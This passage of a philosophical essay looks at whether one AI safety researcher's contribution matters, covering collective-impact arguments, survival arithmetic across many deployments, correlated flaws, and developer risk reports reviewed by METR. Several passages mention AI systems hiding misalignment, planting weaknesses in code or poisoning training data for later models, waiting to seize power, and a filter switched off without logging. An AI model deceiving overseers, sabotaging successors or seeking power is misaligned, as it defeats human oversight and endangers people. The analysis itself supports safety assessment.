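Nefsky also argues that expected value gives the wrong answer even if every notch counts. Suppose there is only one victim, each notch does a fifth of a barely perceptible harm, and each torturer gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. The massage seems to outweigh the harm, so each torturer appears to act acceptably, even though together they leave the victim in agony.

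The blog post *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020) replies that the single-victim case has nothing to do with inefficacy. If each massage is worth more than one notch of pain, then a thousand massages are worth more than a thousand notches. Anyone who finds this repugnant is objecting to the idea that many small pleasures can together outweigh one person's agony. The same objection would arise if a single torturer caused all the pain and a thousand spectators enjoyed it. The post adds that even a tiny increase in pain can be a serious harm if it lasts for decades, and that it may count for more when the victim is already badly off. The post seems right that the case raises a problem for adding up benefits across people and doesn't show that small contributions are worthless.

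The dispute about vagueness is more relevant to AI. Suppose people gradually lose influence because the AI systems they consult flatter them, and one researcher's work makes those systems slightly more honest. Each of a billion users might then be better informed, but by too little for anyone to detect. It is hard to say whether this would make anybody freer, just as it is hard to say whether one drop of water relieves any of Parfit's thirsty men.

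Other losses come in whole units, such as deaths. If the researcher prevents one part in 100,000 of a loss of 8 billion lives, that saves 80,000 people. As Venkatesh says of global poverty, help that looks small beside a huge problem may matter a great deal to the person who receives it, such as a child who gets an education. So a person who moves from a pass-or-fail problem to a graded one should find out whether a small part of the loss is a few people's whole lives or a small part of everyone's.

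### Helping without making a difference

One way to deal with imperceptible contributions is to look for reasons to contribute that do not depend on the effects. The philosopher Christopher Kutz says that a person who adds her pint to the water cart intentionally does her part in a joint project and shares authorship of its result. Nefsky replies that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, because someone who doubts that her pint helps the project will also doubt that pouring it in counts as doing her part. If expressing solidarity were enough, she could hold up a supportive banner and keep her water, and the AI researcher could sign an open letter and go back to her old job.

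Nefsky thinks we need to show how an act can be useful even if it makes no difference. Her example is the 2016 American presidential election. Many people who voted for Hillary Clinton thought their vote did something towards getting her elected. Nefsky doubts they imagined that the result would depend on one ballot. They had some other idea of progress in mind, and she thinks they were right to.

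*The problem of collective impact* (Asker, 2023) describes her account as setting two conditions for when a person's act could help. When the person acts, it must be possible that the outcome will fail to come about at least partly because too few people acted in that way, and also possible that it will come about at least partly because enough people did. Suppose passengers on a sinking ship are bailing out water with buckets, but infallible pumps will start just before it is too late. If the passengers bail fast enough, each bucketful will be part of what kept the ship afloat, but no passenger will have helped, because the ship was never going to sink. Without the pumps, each could have helped, even if the ship would have floated with one bucketful more or less inside it.

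By this standard, the researcher has a reason to contribute as long as it is still open whether there will be enough safety work. The loss need not come in degrees, since the conditions can also hold for a takeover that either happens or doesn't. Nefsky also thinks the resulting obligation doesn't require contributing at every opportunity. A person concerned about the climate must skip enough drives over the years, but no particular trip need be wrong.

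Asker's main objection is that Nefsky's reason to help seems as easy to outweigh as the expected-value reason she rejects. Nefsky rejects expected value partly because a tiny chance of a benefit, or a chance of a tiny benefit, gives a reason that almost anything could outweigh. But she accepts that the reason to help is also weaker when the contribution is small or the outcome is nearly settled. Large problems often have both features. For example, governments could do far more about factory farming than shoppers could, and there may never be enough shoppers to matter, so each shopper has a small chance of making a small contribution. Asker sees no good explanation of why a small expected contribution should count for a lot when a small expected harm counts for little.

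This is a strong objection. But if there really are cases without thresholds, Nefsky's account still gives people a reason to act in them, while the expected-value account may not.

In *What Is the Point of Helping?*, Fanciullo doubts that Nefsky's account picks out the right cases. He replaces the other 9,999 people around the water cart with 9,999 machines, each as likely to release a pint as the person it replaces. Machines can't act, so it is no longer possible that the men will stay thirsty because too few others *acted*, and Nefsky's account seems to imply that the last person has no reason to add her pint. Then Fanciullo brings the people back, but makes them selfish and stands them on a slippery floor, where many will fall and spill their water into the cart by accident. Now the account implies that she does have a reason. Her pint does the same thing in both cases, and the odds are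 the same, so it is strange that she should have a reason in only one of them. The machine case is more realistic for AI safety, because automated systems already do some of the research. Whether a researcher's contribution is worth making surely doesn't depend on whether those systems count as agents.

Hindriks gives the stakes a larger role. Suppose people have searched a shopping mall for an hour for a lost teddy bear and will probably not find it now. They may reasonably go home. If they were looking for a lost child with the same chance of success, it would be outrageous to stop. Hindriks concludes that people must contribute only if their act raises the probability of success enough and success is likely enough, but that what counts as enough is lower when more is at stake. He adds that when too few people are willing to contribute, a person may have a duty to recruit others. On this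 view, the researcher could be obliged to try to save humanity even if success were very unlikely, but not if it were impossible.

### A certain loss instead of a risk

The 10,000-person model lets us compare the two kinds of problem directly. In the original version, the contributors lower the risk of losing everything from 20% to 10%. In the new version, humanity is certain to lose 20% of the future's value if nobody contributes and 10% if all 10,000 people do. Each contributor reduces the loss by the same amount.

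That amount is 10% of the future's value divided by 10,000, or one part in 100,000, and the researcher is certain to save it. In the original version, she had a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving everything. If the future is worth 100, her contribution raises its expected value from 89.999 to 90 in both versions.

A person who cares only about expected value should be indifferent between the risky version and the certain one, so she should accept both or turn down both. If she thinks one chance in 100,000 is too little to give up a career for, she should turn down the certain version too.

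Someone who treats small probabilities as zero will see it differently. If she ignores any chance below 1 in 10,000, she will give her work full weight in the new version but none in the original. The same goes for a donor who can't bear the thought that her gift might achieve nothing. St Jules was right that these are the people who may find a graded problem more attractive, though the previous section's objections to both attitudes still apply.

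The benefit in the new version is certain only because it assumes that the field's work is useful. Suppose there is an even chance that present methods are worthless, and that otherwise they would eliminate the whole 20% loss. The researcher then has a 50% chance of saving two parts in 100,000. That chance is far from tiny, so people who ignore tiny probabilities can doubt the methods a good deal and still count this benefit.

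Aversion to risk to the *world* has the opposite effect. A person with this aversion minds a 10% chance of losing everything more than a certain loss of 10%, just as a homeowner would pay more than £30,000 to remove a 10% chance of losing a £300,000 house. This can be represented by scoring each future by the square root of its value, so that a future with a quarter of the possible value gets half the full score. Reducing a certain 10% loss by one part in 100,000 of the total value then raises the score only about 53% as much as removing one chance in 100,000 of losing everything. Aversion to risk can therefore favour either kind of problem, depending on whether a person is more concerned about risk to the world or the risk that her own work achieves nothing.

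### Laws pass or fail

Another assumption in the new version of the model is that every contribution reduces the loss a little. In practice, influence on a graded outcome often depends on yes-or-no decisions. A parliament passes or rejects a law, a company adopts a new training method or keeps the old one, and an editor keeps or cuts a sentence in the document that describes how an AI system should behave. How much influence people keep over the future may be a matter of degree and still depend on a few hundred such decisions.

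On climate change, for example, Kawall worries that estimates like Nolt's will lead people to concentrate on their own emissions, and he recommends political action that could reduce everybody's. This is probably good advice, but someone who campaigns for a carbon tax gives up a small, fairly predictable cut in emissions for a small chance of getting a law passed, even though the harm she is trying to reduce still comes in degrees.

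Suppose the loss in the model falls from 20% to 10% in equal steps, evenly spaced among the contributors, and nobody knows where the first step comes. With more steps, the researcher is more likely to trigger one, but each step reduces the loss by less.

| Number of steps | Example | Chance that her work matters | Share of the future's value saved if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One treaty | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |
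| 10 | Ten national laws | 1 in 1,000 | 1% |
| 100 | A hundred company policies | 1 in 100 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | Separate improvements, one for each contributor | Certain | 0.001% |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the same expected benefit in every row, one part in 100,000. The outcome comes in degrees in all four rows, since the future could have been worth any amount, but she is sure to make a difference only in the last. Someone who ignored chances below 1 in 500 would join the campaign for a hundred company policies but not the one for ten laws, even though the expected benefit of joining either is the same.

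St Jules's third premise is therefore true of some graded problems and false of others. It is most plausible where a large outcome consists of many local ones that people decide separately. A person who drafts rules for how one company's AI treats animals might have a one-in-50 chance of getting a paragraph accepted, which is far better than anyone's chance of preventing extinction. The premise is less plausible where one constitution or one dominant system would determine the values of the whole future, because there may be only a handful of decisions, with thousands of people trying to influence each.

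The contrast also depends on how one person could affect extinction. If the danger is a hidden flaw that researchers can find only by luck, as in the earlier example, that person can be as sure of slightly lowering the chance of extinction as of shifting anyone's values.

Even a successful small change has to last, and the next editor might remove the paragraph about animals. If that paragraph has one chance in a thousand of lasting, its author's chance of affecting the far future falls from one in 50 to one in 50,000, which brings back the tiny probabilities that St Jules hoped to avoid.

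She also has to be right about which change would be better. *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* points out that people who defend not voting often conflate two arguments. They first say that one vote makes no difference, and when somebody shows that it might, they say that nobody can tell which candidate would be better. The second doubt would remain even if their vote were sure to decide the election. This doubt is serious for anyone who wants to adjust the values of a whole civilisation, since thoughtful people disagree about what those values should be.

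### Four kinds of problem

Whether an outcome comes in degrees and whether it responds smoothly to effort are separate matters, so there are four combinations.

| | Stepped response to effort | Smooth response to effort |
|---|---|---|
| **Two-valued outcome** | AI systems take over unless enough countries join a treaty against building them. | Each independent check of a powerful system has a small chance of finding the flaw that would lead to a takeover. |
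| **Graded outcome** | A law could guarantee people any share of the machine economy, but it needs a majority to pass. | Each improvement to a popular AI adviser makes its users' decisions slightly better informed. |

The campaigner for the treaty is trying to prevent a takeover and the campaigner for the law is trying to secure a share of the economy, but they are in much the same position. Each will almost certainly find that the vote would have gone the same way without her. Both need to know how close the vote is likely to be. The share could have been any size, but that doesn't make the law's supporters any more likely to change the result.

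The person who checks powerful systems can be confident of lowering the risk even if she never finds anything. Improving the AI adviser lets someone be confident of changing the outcome itself, which is what St Jules wanted. But that person, unlike the checker, may have to answer Nefsky, because the improvement might be too slight to make any user better off in a way that matters.

Improving the researcher's test for deception could matter only at a threshold or by degrees, depending on how her company uses the scores. If the company refuses to release any model that scores above a fixed limit, a better test matters only if it moves some model across that limit. If its engineers instead use the scores to choose between thousands of small changes to the training data, each improvement in the test could make the finished model a little more honest. She can ask the engineers how they use the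 scores without first settling whether an AI catastrophe would be all-or-nothing.

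## How risks add up over many deployments, and what one person can change

The researcher's test for deception will probably run many times, since her company may use it on every model it deploys for years. In the repeated-risk picture, each deployment carries its own danger, so more deployments give her work more chances to matter. Whether that should ease her doubts depends on whether people could recover from a failure and whether the deployments would fail for separate reasons.

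### Fifty fatal risks

Suppose a company plans *n* deployments, any of which could cause a catastrophe so complete that nobody could try again. Let *p*₁ be the risk from the first deployment, *p*₂ the risk from the second, and so on. Humanity survives the first with probability 1 − *p*₁. If the risks are independent, so that the result of one deployment tells us nothing about the next, it survives the first two with probability (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂), and all of them with probability

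*S* = (1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × … × (1 − *p*ₙ)

With 50 deployments at 0.5% each, *S* is 0.995⁵⁰, or about 77.8%, so the total risk is 22.2%. Adding the risks gives 25%, which is slightly too high because it counts the risk from later deployments even when an earlier one has already caused an irreversible catastrophe.

Making one deployment perfectly safe removes its factor from the product, which raises the chance of survival by *S* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Here that is 0.778 × 0.005/0.995, or about 0.4 percentage points, so the total risk falls from 22.2% to 21.8%. Cutting every deployment's risk by a tenth, from 0.5% to 0.45%, lowers the total to about 20.2%, which is five times the improvement even though each deployment is still almost as dangerous as before. A researcher who slightly improves a training method that all 50 models share may therefore do more good than one who makes a single model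 perfectly safe.

The gain also depends on *S*, so it shrinks as the total risk from the other deployments grows. With 500 deployments at 0.5% each, humanity would have an 8% chance of surviving them all, and making one of them safe would raise that chance by about 0.04 percentage points instead of 0.4.

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that estimates of the value of safety work often leave out the other ways humanity might die out. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) examines an estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie for a $250 billion programme that would cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its present level. In their most favourable model, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 for each year of life it saves. When Thorstad includes the other risks and assumes a total risk of 20% a century, the cost rises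 to between $50 and $200, compared with about $100 for the best global health charities. The programme still prevents as many biological catastrophes, but it saves fewer years of life because something else is more likely to end humanity later.

### Preventing one harm or preventing them all

Suppose the researcher's test has a 1% chance of catching a fatal flaw in any model that has one. Used on all 50 deployments, it lowers the risk of each from 0.5% to 0.495%, and there is about a 1 in 510 chance that humanity survives because of her test. If a single deployment carried the whole 22.2% risk, that chance would be about 1 in 450. Her chance is slightly lower with 50 deployments because a later flaw can still cause a catastrophe after she catches one.

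Limited harms are different because people can repair the damage and carry on. For example, a model might leak private data or break into a company's computers, as Claude models did in 2026. Suppose the researcher has a 1% chance of preventing such a harm at each of 200 deployments. The chance that she prevents none is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so she has about an 87% chance of preventing at least one, and on average she prevents two.

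Her work will still probably make no difference at any particular deployment, but it will probably prevent some harm over the whole series, and later failures won't undo that. Customers whose data stayed private in March still benefit even if another model leaks someone else's data in June. This greatly weakens the inefficacy problem for her, since she no longer has to rely on one unlikely success to justify her career.

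The gap between 87% and 1 in 510 arises partly because the chosen figures make limited harms much more common than fatal flaws. But whatever the figures, she does some good if she prevents at least one limited harm, while humanity survives only if nobody misses a fatal flaw. Adding deployments therefore raises her chance of doing some good and lowers humanity's chance of survival.

Developers can also learn from limited harms, so the risk may fall from one deployment to the next. Barak's optimism about AI depends on this kind of learning.

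But the researcher needs enough deployments for her chances to add up. If she had a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a harm at each deployment, 200 deployments would give her a 0.2% chance of preventing at least one harm, and she would need about 70,000 for a 50% chance. So repetition is most reassuring to people who have a noticeable influence each time, such as a member of a small team that checks every release. Someone with a tiny influence on each deployment would still have to rely on the expected-value reply.

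### When every deployment has the same flaw

The survival formula assumes that deployments are independent, which is doubtful for models from one company. These models are trained in similar ways, and the same people often test them with the same tools, so a mistake in training or testing could affect all of them.

Suppose there is some chance that a company's methods leave the same hidden flaw in all its models. If they do, each deployment has some chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise, every deployment is safe. In each row of the table, a single deployment has a 0.5% risk of catastrophe, but the total risk over 50 deployments varies greatly.

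| Chance that the models share a flaw | Chance that a flawed deployment is fatal | Total risk over 50 deployments |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% | 22.2% |
| 50% | 1% | 19.7% |
| 5% | 10% | 5.0% |
| 0.5% | 100% | 0.5% |

In the last row, the 50 deployments together carry the same risk as one, because they all depend on whether the same flaw exists. If it does, the first deployment is fatal; otherwise, all 50 are safe. If we don't know how the risks are related, we can say only that the total is between the largest single risk (0.5%) and the sum of all 50 (25%).

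The lower total is good news for someone who is confident that each deployment has a risk of 0.5%, but someone else might have reasons to think that the *total* risk is 22.2%. If all of that risk comes from one shared and always fatal flaw, there is a 22.2% chance that the flaw exists, and if it does, the first deployment will be fatal unless someone removes it beforehand. The company's 50 planned releases then amount to a single pass-or-fail event. Repairing one model would not reduce the risk, because the other 49 would still have the flaw, but correcting the training method that causes it would remove the whole risk.

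A good record can be somewhat reassuring. In the third row, 20 safe deployments would lower the chance of a shared flaw from 5% to about 0.6%, because a flawed series would probably have ended by then. This reasoning works only if the flaw can show in every deployment. It would not show in a system that was waiting until it could seize power.

Correlation can also take away the researcher's 87% chance of preventing a limited harm. Suppose all 200 models deceive people in the same way, and there is a 1% chance that her test can detect it. She still prevents two harms on average, because she prevents all 200 if the test works. But she has a 99% chance of preventing none, however many times she uses it.

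Anthropic had a flaw of this kind in one of its safeguards. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant only for internal use accidentally switched off a filter that stops models from giving out dangerous biological information. The error affected about 50,000 outside contractors and 133 million message exchanges, according to *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The setting also turned off the logs, so normal monitoring missed the problem for almost a year. A later review found no evidence of misuse.

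The filter was never running during the 133 million exchanges, so they were not separate chances for it to work. Improving it would not have helped, but anyone who noticed the setting could have protected all of those conversations at once.

### Why a high risk can make safety work less valuable

The survival formula also applies to centuries. People who think that humanity faces a high risk of extinction usually think this makes reducing the risk more important. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that it often does the opposite. He starts from a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski with three assumptions:

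1. Every century of human existence has the same value, *v*.
2. Every century has the same risk of catastrophe, *r*.
3. Every catastrophe means extinction, after which there is no more value.

Let *V* be the expected value of the future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − *r*. If it does, it gains *v* and then faces a future with the same prospects as before, so

*V* = (1 − *r*)(*v* + *V*)

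Solving this gives *V* = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. The future is worth four centuries of human life at a risk of 20% a century, and 999 centuries at a risk of 0.1%.

Suppose somebody removes this century's risk entirely but cannot affect later risks. Humanity is then certain to get this century's value, *v*, and go on to a future worth *V*, so the expected value rises from *V* to *v* + *V*, a gain of *v*. Removing only a fraction *f* of this century's risk gains *f* × *v*.

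Halving a risk is worth the same whatever its size, whether 20% or 2%, because a higher risk means there is more to prevent but a shorter future to protect. By contrast, a reduction of a fixed absolute size, such as a tenth of a percentage point, is worth a hundred times less at a risk of 20% than at 0.2%.

This conflicts with some famous estimates. Bostrom argued that if the Earth could support 10¹⁶ future lives, lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad replies that this reduction must apply to the total risk over the billion years those lives would span. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk would have to stay below about two in a million per century. People today may be able to lower the risk this century, but they have little control over it in the ten million centuries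 that follow.

Thorstad also tries assumptions that favour safety work. If the value of each century rises steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, cutting this century's 20% risk by a tenth is still worth only half as much as the present century. If instead all centuries are worth the same, cutting the risk by a tenth in *every* century is worth only five ninths as much as the present century.

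The researcher's work still matters. In the 10,000-person model, the average contributor saves an expected 80,000 people who are alive now, and Thorstad's argument doesn't change that number. It undermines the further claim that future generations make her work trillions of times more valuable, but she may never have needed that claim to justify her work.

### Will the danger pass?

Someone who thinks the risk is high can reply that it will not stay high. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations pass through a "time of perils" when their technology becomes powerful enough to destroy them, and that those that learn to control it are fairly safe afterwards. If humanity is in such a period, surviving it could secure a very long future.

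Thorstad calculates the effect of this in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his argument. The table assumes a 20% risk per century during the dangerous period and shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
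| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

So the reply works only if the danger passes soon and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who faces the same daily risk for a year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on protection, because a long life may follow. The second will almost certainly die before the year ends, and might do better to enjoy the time left.

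Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so sharply. If risk is high because people have invented destructive technologies, they will presumably invent worse ones later. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would reduce the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. For example, a united humanity would care about everyone's safety, while a single country might care only about its own. But he calculates that for a country with a twentieth of the world's people, unity could make safety at most twenty times as important. For China and India, which each have more than 15% of the world's people, the factor would be below seven.

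A model by Leopold Aschenbrenner gives a more precise reason for hope. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend a growing share of their wealth on safety. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he points out that the model treats consumption as the source of danger. The risks that worry people most, such as AI and engineered diseases, come from new technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it. Countries may also underspend on safety because each hopes others will pay for it.

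These are good objections to a general faith in progress, but they leave out the argument that matters most here, which Thorstad sets aside in a footnote. AI itself could end the dangerous period, perhaps by giving one body enough control to manage every later risk. Someone who thinks that the first aligned superintelligence could contain all later failures, as the one-shot view requires, expects the danger to be short. If instead each new system will be as dangerous as the last, Thorstad's limit applies.

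Removing this century's risk can be worth a lot even to someone who isn't confident that the danger will pass. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall to 0.01% per century after this one, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 20% forever. Removing this century's risk would then be worth about 200 centuries on average, almost all from the less likely case. To overturn this result, Thorstad's doubts would have to make that case extremely improbable, and they don't seem strong enough to do so. But the result depends on a safe period lasting thousands of centuries, which nobody has ever experienced.

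### Can we add up the ratings in risk reports?

Applying the survival formula to AI requires a risk estimate for each deployment, and developers' assessments of their own systems are an obvious source. Anthropic (2025) assessed Claude Opus 4 and applied the result to Opus 4.1, which it considered similar enough, but not to Sonnet 4.5 or Haiku 4.5. In a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible".

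Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers several models together and assesses each type of threat separately. The rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for cybersecurity specialists.

Risk ratings like "low" can't be combined into a total risk without numbers. Ten independent systems rated "low" have a total risk of about 1% if the word means 0.1%, and about 18% if it means 2%. Both readings seem compatible with ordinary English, but whether most people found the total acceptable would depend on which one was meant.

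Precise numbers would not be enough, because the assessments rely on shared evidence. The August argument relies partly on experience with earlier Anthropic models to conclude that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the new ones. This evidence is sensible to use, but if earlier models successfully hid their misalignment, it is misleading about all of their successors, and the ratings could all be wrong for the same reason.

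Some threats also involve more than one system. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic considers whether a model might plant weaknesses in code to help future misaligned models, or poison their training data. If a later model used such a weakness to cause a catastrophe, both models would have contributed to it. Adding the first model's risk to the second's would count that catastrophe twice, while assessing the second model alone might miss the first model's role.

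The August report treats reversible and irreversible threats separately when it considers safeguards. This distinction matters to anyone adding up harms across deployments, because they can count limited harms one by one, but an irreversible catastrophe may leave no later deployments to count.

In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the part of the August report about AI systems speeding up AI research. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. One of Anthropic's warning thresholds is the point at which AI doubles the overall speed of the company's research.

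Anthropic had said publicly that the speed-up was "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in its private version. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR also estimated how much faster Anthropic's models were improving by October. Most of its team settled on about twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times.

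Outsiders can do little to narrow that range. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so even people who saw everything remained very uncertain. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had less to work with, because their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relied entirely on the company's internal report.

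METR's agreement that the risk was low in July is reassuring about that month, but much less informative about a long series of deployments, because faster research could make later models more dangerous. Suppose the risk is 0.1% at the first deployment and multiplies by 1.05 with each new one. The fiftieth deployment has a risk of only about 1.1%, which a developer might still call low, but the total risk over all 50 is about 19%. If the risk had stayed at 0.1%, the total would have been about 5%. Even if every report were accurate, a reader who looked at them one at a time could badly underestimate the total risk.

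The ratings therefore don't support adding up risks across systems, but they aren't a reason to ignore the total. It is better to estimate the total directly. METR (2025) planned to do this by assessing each company as a whole, instead of one model at a time, and combining the results into an estimate for the industry. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first step, a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

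Risks may also be correlated across companies, because rivals may use similar training methods and trust the same kinds of test. The researcher could help by checking whether her test for deception fails in the same way on different companies' models. If it does, clean results across those companies are much weaker evidence than they look, and correcting the test would improve the assessment of all their models.
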